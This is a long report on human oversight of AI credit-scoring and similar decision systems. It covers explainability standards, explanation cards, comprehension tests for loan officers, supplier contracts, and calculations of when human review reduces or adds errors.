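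The comparison should include how staff use each model, where the case for simple models is weaker. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a simple model's formula were no better at catching its serious errors than people who couldn't, and were sometimes worse. Interpretable models more reliably help validators, who can check the rules directly. They also help applicants, because the reasons they receive describe the actual calculation. The loan officer still has to find out about the applicant's savings, because neither model includes them.

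According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors has suggested a compromise in which insurers use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. A bank could do the same by scoring applicants with an interpretable model and running a complex one in the background. If their scores for an applicant differed widely, an officer would review the file more closely. The officer could then focus on doubtful cases without having to explain the complex model, though this would not help when both models were wrong in the same way.

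### Accepting the model with safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would sometimes let banks use a complex model that does not meet the usual standard of explainability. They argue that a ban could prevent banks from managing risks better and improving their services. Their paper is a set of proposals for supervisors rather than a rule, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The bank rates each use of AI by its risk, and sets a higher standard of explainability where it must justify decisions to customers or supervisors, or where errors would be costly.
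2. The developers justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios, including some with very different data.
3. If the complex model still falls short of the standard, the supervisor can allow an exception, but only if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" and the shortfall is limited.
4. The bank adds safeguards to make up for the missing explanation, and prepares to stop using the model quickly if it finds a serious fault.

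The Swiss supervisor FINMA already does something like the first step by examining explainability in greater depth when a firm has to justify its decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. Under this approach, a system that refuses loans would face a higher standard than one that sorts the bank's post.

The third step is harder to apply because there is no accepted measure of an explanation's quality. A supervisor could easily confirm that a model is two percentage points more accurate, but would have to judge whether its explainability falls short by a little or a lot. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also expect that the supervisor's staff would need considerable training to understand the bank's explanations.

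Each safeguard catches some problems and misses others. The loan examples are illustrations:

| Safeguard | In the loan case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | The system can approve loans but never refuse them | Applicants it wrongly approves |
| Better data management | The system gives no score if the income figure is missing or out of date | Accurate data that give the wrong picture, such as a low balance at one bank |
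| Stability testing | Validators run the same applications again, with small changes | Errors that the model makes consistently |
| Circuit breaker | The system stops automatically if refusals suddenly double | Single errors and slow changes |
| Outcome monitoring | The bank compares predictions with actual repayments | Refused applicants who would have repaid |

The gap in outcome monitoring matters especially to the people affected. The bank will find out if a borrower it approved fails to repay, but it can't learn whether a refused applicant's score of 78 was too low, because it never lends to her. It could reduce the problem by lending to a few applicants just below the threshold and seeing how many repay. The bank would lose some money to defaults, and it would learn little about people with far lower scores.

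Output floors limit how far a bank's own model can reduce the capital it must hold. Suppose a standard method requires a bank to hold €8 million against a group of loans, while the bank's own model produces €5 million. With a floor of 70 per cent of the standard amount, the bank must hold at least €5.6 million. The Basel Committee's later standards, Basel III, already include such floors and exclude the most advanced methods for some kinds of risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could set a stricter floor for complex AI models. At 85 per cent, for example, the bank would need €6.8 million. They also suggest allowing such models only for certain risks and loans.

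A capital floor works even if nobody understands the model, because it limits the harm from any error that makes the capital figure too low. A refused applicant has no equivalent protection. A bank can't protect her by adding a few points to everyone's score, since it would then approve more people who cannot repay and still refuse some who can. Restricted use comes closest, because if only a person may refuse a loan, somebody has to look at her file.

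Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would also require human oversight as a safeguard when a model is insufficiently explainable. This is the weakest part of their proposal, because the overseer would have to find errors in the models that are hardest to understand. In the experiments described earlier, even professionals often missed errors when they were given an explanation. Oversight is therefore a poor substitute for explanation unless the overseer has facts that the model lacks.

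### Is accountability enough without a person in every decision?

Some officials doubt that a bank should rely on case-by-case review at all. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important. Someone senior would then answer for the system's results, whether or not a person had approved each one.

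There is a good case for holding senior managers accountable instead of relying on staff to check each decision. Staff do not reliably catch a model's errors, and a bank that checks millions of card payments for fraud cannot have someone approve each one before the sale goes through. Senior managers can also change the supplier, the threshold or the number of staff, which a loan officer cannot do. If a manager must answer for the results, she can't blame an officer who clicked "refuse" on a score that nobody had explained to him. That would address Green's worry that human oversight lets organisations shift the blame.

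But accountability usually comes after the harm. The Australian official who oversaw Robodebt faced findings of misconduct in 2024, nearly five years after income averaging stopped and much longer after many people received their debts. The prospect of such findings may make other managers more careful, but it does little to help someone who needs a loan this month.

A senior manager also sees the system mainly through averages. Her reports might show that 84 per cent of decisions are right and that defaults are falling, even if the system refuses every applicant who keeps their savings elsewhere. She depends on officers to recognise that problem and validators to explain it to her. The OCC's 2021 handbook stressed that banks need people who can explain models to the board in non-technical terms. A manager can be accountable without understanding every decision, but she cannot manage the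 system well if nobody below her understands them either.

Making senior managers accountable for a model also cannot replace the applicant's rights to human intervention and to reasons specific to her own case.

The two approaches conflict less if the bank reviews only some decisions. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications and refuses 3,000 of them. Spending three minutes on every application would take 500 hours, and most of the reviews would be cursory. If 300 refused applicants objected or sent new information, officers could spend half an hour on each case in 150 hours. They would also be reviewing the cases where they are most likely to have information that wasn't in the model's inputs. For the other decisions, the bank would rely on testing, monitoring and a manager who answers for the results.

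This arrangement depends on applicants knowing what they can object to, which the parents in the Dutch childcare scandal could not find out. Even with clear reasons, some people will lack the time or confidence to reply, or will assume that the computer must be right. The bank would have to review a random sample of uncontested refusals and give its officers enough time to phone the applicants and ask what is missing from the file.

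## What would a standard for non-specialist users have to require?

Most of the rules described so far call for staff to understand an AI system but don't specify how well, or how anyone would check. A technical standard could specify both. Standards bodies write these documents so that different organisations can meet the same requirement and an outsider can verify that they have. For the loan officer, a useful standard would set a testable level of understanding, for example that nine in ten officers can correctly say what a score of 78 means.

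### What do existing standards cover?

NIST (2021) proposed four principles of explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs ("explanation"), and individual users should be able to understand them ("meaningful"). The reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy"). The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough ("knowledge limits"). Separating "meaningful" from "explanation accuracy" is useful because a reason can be easy to understand and still wrong. But the principles don't specify how well users must understand the reasons, so a provider could call its display meaningful without showing it to any loan officers.

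IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems, is easier to test. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, level 1 is roughly a manual with example scenarios, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in another situation. An assessor can check whether a product has these features, but not whether they work for its users. For example, the bars on the loan officer's screen might help the system reach level 3 even if he misreads them.

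Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists two newer international standards as published. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to explainability and interpretability, and the objectives they can serve for different groups. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that different groups may need about an AI system, according to the abstract in DIN's *Information technology* (2024). Both could help a provider decide what to put in a manual, but neither sets a level of understanding that the manual's readers should reach.

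In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. It describes six kinds of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, the data behind it and who is responsible for it. It also advises organisations to train the staff who use a system's results, so it is more relevant to the loan officer than the international standards are. But it sets no pass mark, so an organisation could follow it by running a course without measuring what anyone learned.

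### The European drafts

The standards for the EU's AI Act will matter more. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. The two drafts that concern the loan officer are prEN 18229-2 on transparency, for Article 13, and prEN 18229-3 on human oversight, for Article 14.

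The human oversight and transparency standards are both unfinished. In February 2026 a single draft still covered transparency, human oversight and logging, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The German standards body DIN published the human oversight draft on 7 August and gave the German public until 7 October to comment. The transparency standard was still a draft on 3 November, according to *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE.

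Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has so far published a reference to only one standard for the Act, EN 18286 on providers' quality management. The public enquiry on that standard closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few national votes in favour, and the reference appeared about ten months later. As a rough estimate, if the human oversight standard took as long, its reference would appear around August 2027, four months before the duties for credit scoring begin.

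The contents list of the human oversight draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), looks promising because it includes clauses on helping "designated persons" interpret outputs, training material for them, and testing for automation bias. But the clauses on automation bias and interpretation together take up less than two pages, which leaves little room for a test method. The only clause on reviewers' competence is under remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The transparency draft is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it probably deals more with what providers write than with what users understand.

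The same European committee has already published a competence standard for professional AI ethicists, EN 18274, which divides their competencies into knowledge, skills and attitudes. A similar standard for loan officers should therefore be feasible, though they would need a much shorter list of competencies.

Frontline staff and consumers will find it hard to influence these drafts. ETUC notes that projects are confidential while work continues, and reading the human oversight draft costs at least €105.20. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for a more open process.

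### Eight requirements

A standard for non-specialist users could have eight requirements. The provider would meet most of them because it knows the model, and the bank would add what depends on its own rules and staff.

| Requirement | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| A named user and task | Loan officers without training in machine learning, deciding on personal loans |
| The questions this user must be able to answer | "What does 78 mean?" "What does the score leave out?" "What can I tell her about applying again?" |
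| A plain statement of what the output means | "Of 100 applicants with data like hers, the system expects 78 to repay in full." |
| Its uncertainty and known failure conditions | "The score is less reliable for people who keep most of their savings at other banks." |
| What users may and may not conclude from the explanation | "The bars do not show how much her score would rise if she saved more." |
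| Evidence that the explanation is faithful | Results from recalculating past cases with changed inputs |
| What to do in doubt | Who can pause or change the decision, and how to reach them |
| Renewal after each change | New checks when the provider retrains the model or the bank moves the threshold |

The provider has to name the user because a manual for "deployers" may suit only the bank's validator. A description such as "a loan officer who has ten minutes for each file" is much more specific, and it also determines who should take part in a test. The provider also has to name the task because people can use the same output for different purposes. In the pneumonia example, a low predicted risk of death under standard care did not mean that a patient could safely go without that care.

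Questions make a general duty to understand testable, because someone can mark the answers right or wrong. The questions should come from the work itself, so the provider should watch loan officers and read the letters that applicants send. Günther and colleagues give examples of questions that matter in practice, such as whether earning more would be enough to get a loan, or how a change in a patient's blood pressure would affect a prediction. An engineer might instead ask which input has the highest SHAP value, but an officer could answer that correctly and still give bad advice.

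A plain statement of the output has to include what kind of number it is, what event it predicts, and whether a higher number is better or worse. It should also explain where the number comes from. The bank doesn't lend to applicants who score 78, so nobody has checked that estimate unless the provider has data from another lender or from before the bank set its threshold. An officer who knew this would be more willing to consider new evidence from an applicant.

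The provider must describe failure conditions in terms the officer can recognise. If a warning says the system is "less reliable for applicants who moved to this country in the past two years", he can check the file to see whether it applies. He cannot do this with "reduced performance on data unlike the training set", which may be accurate, because he has never seen the training set. The provider should also give an error rate for each group named in a warning where it has enough cases, because a system that is correct in 84 per cent of cases overall could be much less accurate for recent arrivals.

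### Explanation cards

The explanation card, from a 2026 paper by Günther and colleagues, is the most developed proposal for telling users what they may conclude from an explanation. The provider supplements the output of a tool such as SHAP with findings about how far the explanation holds and instructions for reading it. To make a card, the provider establishes a technical guarantee about that particular explanation, then translates the guarantee into ordinary language.

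For a counterfactual explanation, the main guarantee is a range of data within which the advice works:

> f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u

Here f is the model's score, t is the approval threshold, x is a person's data, and l and u are the lower and upper limits for each input. The suggested data, such as a balance of $14,000 at age 32, must lie within these limits.

Günther and colleagues based their loan card on the German credit data and could read the range directly from the decision tree. Each path from the top of the tree to a final decision is a series of conditions, such as "savings above 100 marks" and "no current account", and everyone who meets all of them gets the same decision. The conditions on the path to approval therefore show how far the applicant's data can change before the advice may fail.

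| What the provider established | What the card tells the applicant |
|---|---|
| A nearby case that the model would approve | You were refused because you have no savings. Open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. |
| The advice holds over a range of data | Saving more than 100 marks also works, as long as you do not open a current account. Your housing and any other loans make no difference. |
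| Outside that range there is no guarantee | A new job or another dependant, for example, could lead to a different decision. |
| The same change works for similar people | Applicants under 26.5 with no current account and less than 100 marks in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice. |

The last row would especially help a loan officer, because it shows that he cannot repeat the same advice to a 40-year-old. The line about the current account needs care, because a reader could take it as a recommendation about managing her money when it only describes how this tree sorts applicants.

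The range also answers the mathematical objection from the researchers' 2025 paper that explanations of complex models may reveal nothing about how those models behave. The researchers prove that a counterfactual with such a range is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. A guarantee that higher savings would also work is not enough if it covers only people whose other details exactly match the applicant's. With finely measured data, practically nobody else matches exactly, so the guarantee rules out nothing about how the model treats other people.

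Even a very narrow range satisfies the theorem. Advice that worked only for balances between $13,990 and $14,010 would be informative in the mathematical sense but useless to the applicant. The card has to state the range so that she can see how narrow it is.

Günther and colleagues also designed a SHAP card for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. It defines a group of similar patients by ranges of age, blood pressure and other data, then plots their SHAP values for each input. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when one input, such as age, varies and the others stay the same. The doctor can read the chart as roughly the effect of that input if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

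A theorem supports this reading, but its guarantee weakens as the number of inputs grows. Suppose that, within the group, each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own input, with a leftover variance of at most ε. The theorem shows that a simple sum of separate terms then imitates the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. This bound is 9ε for three inputs and 400ε for 20.

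They acknowledge that SHAP cards are naturally more technical than counterfactual ones, and hope someone will develop simpler versions. A loan officer who misreads two bars may do no better with a chart of dots, a curve and two dotted lines. The SHAP card may suit a validator or a doctor with time to study it, while the officer could get a one-sentence explanation based on the same checks.

Cards move responsibility from the user to the provider. The provider has to work out which conclusions hold and state them before the officer sees the explanation, so the officer no longer has to know that a SHAP value is not the effect of changing an input. If the card wrongly states that any balance above $14,000 is enough, an auditor can recalculate the score with $16,000 and show that the provider's statement is false. The researchers argue that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI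 Act and give deployers material for the explanations they must provide under Article 86.

Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on users. They leave it to future studies to examine how people intuitively interpret explanations and whether the cards reduce mistakes. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues, who found that people understood counterfactual explanations better when they described a region instead of a single point. This supports one part of the design, but people may still overlook the warning about changing jobs or give it too much weight.

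The method also has a technical limit. The range is easy to read from a decision tree, but a small enough tree is already interpretable. The researchers used random forests mainly to illustrate irregular behaviour and did not calculate ranges for them. A bank with a complex model would need another way to guarantee the range, and testing a sample of points within it could miss an exception.

### Evidence, doubt and changes

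A card can describe a range accurately even when the reasons next to it are wrong, so the standard should also require evidence that the reasons are faithful to the model. There is no accepted measure of faithfulness, but the provider can test specific claims. It could take 1,000 past refusals, replace one input at a time with its baseline value and recalculate the score. If the input with the longest bar also changed the score most in 930 cases, the provider could state on the card that the main reason passed this check 93 times in 100. Inputs that matter only in combination would need a separate test.

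Likewise, the provider of the recruiter's screening tool should label the tool's comments as explanations only if they pass a similar test.

Users also need instructions for what to do when they doubt an output, because understanding a problem isn't enough to correct it. An officer who knows that the score leaves out savings held elsewhere must also know whether he may set it aside, what evidence he needs and who can help. The draft European standard has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. For the officer, these could mean deciding without the score, approving a loan despite it, or reopening a refusal after the letter has gone out. The provider cannot know who at the bank has these powers, so the bank should have to add their names to the instructions before it starts using the system.

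Any change to the model can make a correct card wrong. If retraining raises the balance the applicant needs from $14,000 to $17,000, an officer using an old card will give her a false figure. Changing the threshold, inputs, SHAP baseline or underlying language model can have similar effects. The provider should repeat the technical checks after every such change.

Repeating the user tests every time would be expensive and often unnecessary. Günther and colleagues point out that software can insert new results into text templates. If only the figure changes, loan officers who understood "$14,000" will understand "$17,000". If the score changes from a probability to a rank, the provider needs new wording and a new test.

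### A comprehension test

Medicine leaflets provide a model for testing whether ordinary people understand technical information. Since 2005, EU law has required manufacturers to consult target groups of patients about the leaflets that come with medicines. Under the Commission's 2009 guideline on readability, a company first tries its questions on a few people, then usually tests the leaflet in two rounds of ten participants, who can consult it as they answer. For each question, 90 per cent of participants should find the information, and 90 per cent of those should show that they understand it. That is 81 per cent overall, so the practical pass mark is 16 out of 20 participants.

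In the United States, manufacturers run label comprehension studies for non-prescription medicines. Under the Food and Drug Administration's 2010 guidance, the manufacturer sets a target for each message in advance, based on the harm a misunderstanding could do, because there is no single pass mark. The target is often 90 per cent for the most important warnings and lower for other information.

An AI provider could combine the two approaches. It would recruit people like the intended users, give them the screen and the card, and ask them to handle realistic files. They should not have helped to write the card or seen the questions before. The provider would decide in advance which answers pass:

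| Question to the loan officer | An answer that passes | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| What does 78 mean? | About 78 in 100 applicants with data like hers would repay, by the system's estimate | She did better than 78 per cent of applicants |
| She has $20,000 at another bank. Does the score reflect that? | No, it counts only her balance here | Yes, the system checks her finances |
| Will $14,000 be enough in two years? | It would be enough today, but her age, her income or the model may change | Yes, the system has confirmed it |
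| She shows you a statement from the other bank. What do you do? | Record it and use the procedure for changing the decision | Tell her that the score is final |
| Another applicant scores 70, and nothing in his file suggests an error. What do you do? | Follow the bank's normal procedure | Approve him because scores are unreliable |

The last question is meant to identify officers who have learned to distrust every score. Without it, a card full of warnings could pass the test and still lead staff to overturn good decisions. At least one question should also test for a mistake that the explanation makes likely, such as reading a bar as the effect of saving more.

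### How many people have to pass?

Suppose that 90 per cent of all loan officers would understand the card. If the provider picks officers at random, the chance that the first one understands it is 0.9, and the chance that all of the first n do is 0.9ⁿ:

> 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052  
> 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If 90 per cent or fewer of all officers understood the card, 29 passes out of 29 would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A provider that gets this result can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of officers understand the card. A result of 28 out of 28 falls just short of supporting that claim.

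A result of 18 out of 20 is also 90 per cent, but establishes much less. To find out how much, one looks for the share p at which 18 or more passes would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

> p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + 190p¹⁸(1 − p)² = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of 20, 19 and 18 passes, and the solution is about 0.72. The provider can therefore claim only that at least 72 per cent of officers understand the card. If the true share were 80 per cent, the provider would get 18 or more passes about one time in five. By the same method, meeting the pass mark for medicine leaflets, 16 out of 20, shows only that at least about 60 per cent understand. This is less of a problem for leaflets because the main purpose of these small rounds of testing is to find and rewrite confusing passages.

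Requiring 29 out of 29 is hard on good cards. If 95 per cent of officers understand the card, there is only a 23 per cent chance that 29 in a row will pass. A larger sample can allow some failures and still support the same claim:

| People tested | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if 95% of all users understand |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |
| 89 | 4 | 54% |

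A provider could therefore use small rounds to improve the card and one larger test to establish the level. It must choose the size of the final test beforehand and report every attempt. If exactly 90 per cent of users understand a card, a provider that tests it on ten new groups of 29 has a 38 per cent chance of at least one perfect result.

The standard also has to define what counts as a pass. If 90 per cent of officers answer each of five questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 59 per cent would get all five right. For medicine leaflets, the 16 people who pass can be different for each question. It would be safer to require a loan officer to correctly answer every question where a mistake could harm an applicant, since he has to use these answers together.

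The calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of the users. Volunteers from a customer the provider favours are probably keener and better trained than most users, and recruiting more of them would not correct that bias.

### Would such a standard work in practice?

A standard can cover systems as different as a credit score, a hospital alarm and a recruitment agent if it sets how explanations are tested and leaves their content open. The content has to vary, as Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) accept in the draft of NIST's four principles, because different users need different types of explanation. Leaflets for a painkiller and a cancer drug also contain different information, yet the same kind of test works for both.

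The objection is stronger for the choice of questions, because a provider could choose easy ones. The standard should therefore require some topics in every test, such as what the output means and what it leaves out, and supervisors in each field could add others. A bank's supervisor might require a question about applying again, while a hospital might need one about how quickly a nurse must respond. AI agents would still be hard to cover. A provider can test whether a recruiter understands a request to approve ten interviews, but not whether he would understand every situation an agent might create.

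Simple wording can also mislead. "With $14,000 you would have been approved" is clear, but people can easily mistake it for a promise. Adding the conditions makes it more accurate but also longer, and in the apartment experiments extra information seemed to distract people from an obvious error. A test can show whether a wording is too simple or too detailed, because it checks for the likely mistake as well as the correct meaning. If the provider can't find a wording that passes, it should not show that explanation to non-specialists. The officer could then work from the plain statement of the score and recalculate it when an applicant asks about a change.

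The most serious objection is that tests measure the quality of documents, not decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess requirements such as effective human oversight, which includes staying aware of automation bias. An officer may explain 78 perfectly in a quiet room but click "refuse" without thinking on a busy afternoon. A provider could also write its card to suit the test.

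Using realistic files and changing them for each test would reduce the second problem but not remove the first. People who can predict a model don't always catch its errors, so a pass does not prove that oversight works. A failure is more conclusive. If many officers cannot say what 78 means with the card in front of them and time to read it, they are unlikely to do better on the fortieth file of the day, and the provider should rewrite the card before anyone uses it to decide on a loan.

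## How can an organisation build this ability and check that it exists?

A provider can test its explanation card on loan officers before it sells the system, but only the bank can find out whether its own officers catch errors on a busy day, when a manager is counting the files they finish. The bank also has to make this checking possible, starting with a contract that gives it a record of how the system produced each decision. Without that record, an officer cannot explain a refusal.

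### What should the bank get from its supplier?

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports the British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46 per cent reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34 per cent reported a complete one. The partial understanding was largely due to third-party models. It persisted even though 81 per cent of the firms using AI already had some explanation method and 64 per cent used SHAP. The 118 respondents assessed their own understanding, and a firm could claim to understand a system because two specialists did, so the figures don't show what frontline staff know.

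A newer edition of the survey came out in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24 per cent did so for third-party systems. Third parties supplied 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated as highly material (having the greatest impact). The FCA and the Bank report that 81 per cent of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for these systems. The respondents and questions had changed since 2024, so the two surveys cannot show whether understanding has improved.

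The bank can reasonably rely on a contract that gives it the evidence it needs. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks that evidence. Firms often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model's version, the thresholds or any later processing of the result. For language models, the prompt and the documents the system retrieved may also be missing. If the applicant complains in autumn about a refusal in spring, the bank may still have her score of 78 but not know which version of the model produced it.

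Suppliers also change their models without much warning. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concerns that firms have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. A bank could ask for these terms:

| What the contract should provide | What the bank can then do |
|---|---|
| A record of each decision, with the inputs the model received, the score, the model's version and the explanation on the screen | Tell the applicant what counted against her |
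| Documents on what the output means, known failures and error rates for different groups | Train officers on the errors they are likely to meet |
| Notice of any change to the model, with time to test it | Correct the cards and training before officers use the new version |
| A way to rerun an old case on the version that decided it | Check a disputed reason, or the $14,000 figure |
| Permission to add invented applications to the officers' queue | Test whether officers catch errors |
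| Access to the records after the contract ends | Answer complaints about old decisions |

The bank has to record the rest itself, including the threshold on the day, anything the officer learned from the applicant, and his reasons.

A supplier may not agree to all this. Lewis Silkin says firms increasingly focus on audit rights, transparency about a model's limitations, and the handling of updates when they negotiate, but this doesn't show how often they get these terms. If the supplier won't announce updates, the bank can run the same 100 invented applications every week. A change in their scores would suggest that the model had changed, but wouldn't show why. If the supplier won't explain what the score means, the bank should buy another system. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA has consistently said that firms cannot outsource their responsibility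 to technology vendors.

### Who reviews the decisions, and with how much time?

The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that when risks emerged, these firms had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Before officers handle the first file, the bank should therefore decide who reviews refusals, who can reverse them and who can suspend the system.

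Making many people accountable is not enough, because a loan officer still needs to know which of them can reopen a refusal the same day. In the 2024 survey, 72 per cent of firms made executives accountable for AI and 57 per cent made business users accountable, and most firms named at least three people or bodies.

The reviewer should usually be the officer who talks to applicants, since that officer can discover facts the system lacks. The reviewer also needs a more experienced colleague to consult.

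Permission to override a system's decisions has little effect if staff can't use it. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, said the reasons included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

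The bank can find out how much time officers need by timing careful reviews during a trial. If checking a file and phoning the applicant takes 15 minutes, an officer with 40 files a day would need ten hours to review them all properly, so the bank would have to employ more officers or send each of them fewer files. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, insurance supervisors suggest that a system should fail safely or pass a case to a person when it lacks sufficient confidence under unexpected conditions. This would reduce the number of reviews, but the system may have quite high confidence in its decision about an applicant whose savings are missing from its data.

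A bank can penalise overrides without meaning to. If an officer approves a loan against the score and the borrower defaults, his manager will see the loss, but if he wrongly refuses someone, nobody will know that she would have repaid. He is safest following the score, especially if an override needs a two-page form and acceptance needs one click. The bank could ask for the same short note in both cases, and judge him on whether his reasons were sound when he decided rather than on whether the borrower repaid. It can still limit the size of loan he may approve alone.

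Experiments have not shown that general courses help people catch errors, so most of the training should be practice on case files. Officers could work through a mix of past cases, some that the system decided correctly and some in which it missed something. They would decide each case, write down their reasons and then see the answer. They should do well on files they have not seen before they start reviewing alone.

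### Testing staff with known errors

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants thought understanding a model's inner workings was no longer a workable aim as systems grew more complex. They wanted risk managers to put more emphasis on testing and monitoring results. A bank can test its officers in much the same way, by giving them cases with known errors and recording what they do.

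Airports and hospitals already test staff on cases with known answers. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards whether they spotted them. In the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, staff who read the X-rays also judge regular sets of difficult cases, then learn which cancers they missed and which healthy women they would have called back unnecessarily.

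Since a bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, it should test officers with clear mistakes of fact. For example, an invented file could include a statement showing $20,000 at another bank, which the bank's rules allow officers to count. Two experienced officers should independently agree on the right decision before the bank uses the file. If the officer being tested can learn the missing fact only by phoning the applicant, a colleague can play that role. The software must keep the test result away from real customers and credit records.

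Officers should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which files are invented. Each decision then has one of four results:

| | Officer accepts the output | Officer overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong | Missed error | Correct override |
| The output is right | Correct acceptance | Mistaken override |

The bank should also read the officer's reasons, because he can make the right decision while misunderstanding the score.

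The bank needs to check separately whether he can explain decisions to applicants. It can compare his letters and calls with the decision records, and ask some applicants what counted against them and what they can do next. The FCA found that some firms assumed their AI's outputs were clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood them. One firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints did test the new wording on consumers, who found it clearer.

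### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers correct 30 of the wrong decisions (60 per cent) and miss the other 20. They also overturn 38 of the 950 right decisions (4 per cent). There are now 58 wrong decisions instead of 50, even though the reviewers caught most of the system's errors.

In general, the number of errors after review is

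> N × [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f]

where N is the number of decisions and e is the system's error rate. The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and the false override rate, f, is the share of right decisions that they overturn. Without review there would be N × e errors. Review therefore helps only if it removes more errors than it adds:

> h × e > f × (1 − e)

In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Dividing this by 0.95, the share of right decisions, gives about 0.032, so the false override rate must stay below about 3.2 per cent. The reviewers could overturn at most 29 right decisions and still reduce the total number of errors. Equivalently, more than half of all overrides must be correct. In the example, only 30 of 68 were, or 44 per cent.

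The limit becomes stricter as the system improves. If reviewers always catch 60 per cent of errors, it changes as follows:

| System's error rate | False override rate must stay below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

Reviewers who improved on an old model's decisions could therefore make a better model's decisions worse without changing their habits.

The calculation counts all errors equally, which may not be right. If the bank thought correcting a wrong decision was worth twice as much as avoiding a new error, the 30 corrections would outweigh the 38 mistakes. But a mistaken approval can also leave someone with a debt she can't repay. The bank should set these weights before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose weights that make its review look good.

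If review adds errors, the bank can look for a pattern in the overrides before it removes the reviewers. Suppose 25 of the 30 correct overrides relied on a fact the system did not have, but only 13 of the 38 mistaken ones did. In the other cases, reviewers had weighed the same facts differently from the system. If the bank allowed overrides only for new facts, it would have 25 missed errors and 13 mistaken overrides, a total of 38 errors instead of 58.

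A test with an unrealistic mix of files can make reviewers look more useful than they are. If the same reviewers take a test with 50 wrong outputs and 50 right ones, they will correct 30 of the wrong ones and spoil two of the right ones, which cuts errors from 50 to 22. At work, where 950 of every 1,000 outputs are right, they introduce more errors than they correct. The bank should take the hit rate and the false override rate from the test, but use the system's actual error rate in the formula.

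It also needs many cases. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 inserted errors, their true hit rate could plausibly be between about 45 and 74 per cent. If they overturn 38 of 950 right decisions, the true false override rate could be between about 2.9 and 5.4 per cent, so even this result would not prove that review did harm. An individual officer will see too few inserted errors for a reliable score, so the bank can use his results to coach him but should judge the arrangement as a whole on several months of results from all its officers.

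Real files can supply some of the evidence. A second reviewer can recheck every real override, which in the example means 68 files. Missed errors are harder to find by rechecking, which is the main reason to insert errors. Only 20 of the 932 accepted decisions are wrong, so a random check of 100 would find about two.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Many organisations already count how often staff override a system, because the software records it automatically. But the count alone doesn't show whether staff are doing well. Each of these three teams reviews 1,000 decisions and overrides five:

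| Team | Wrong outputs | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 5 | 55 |

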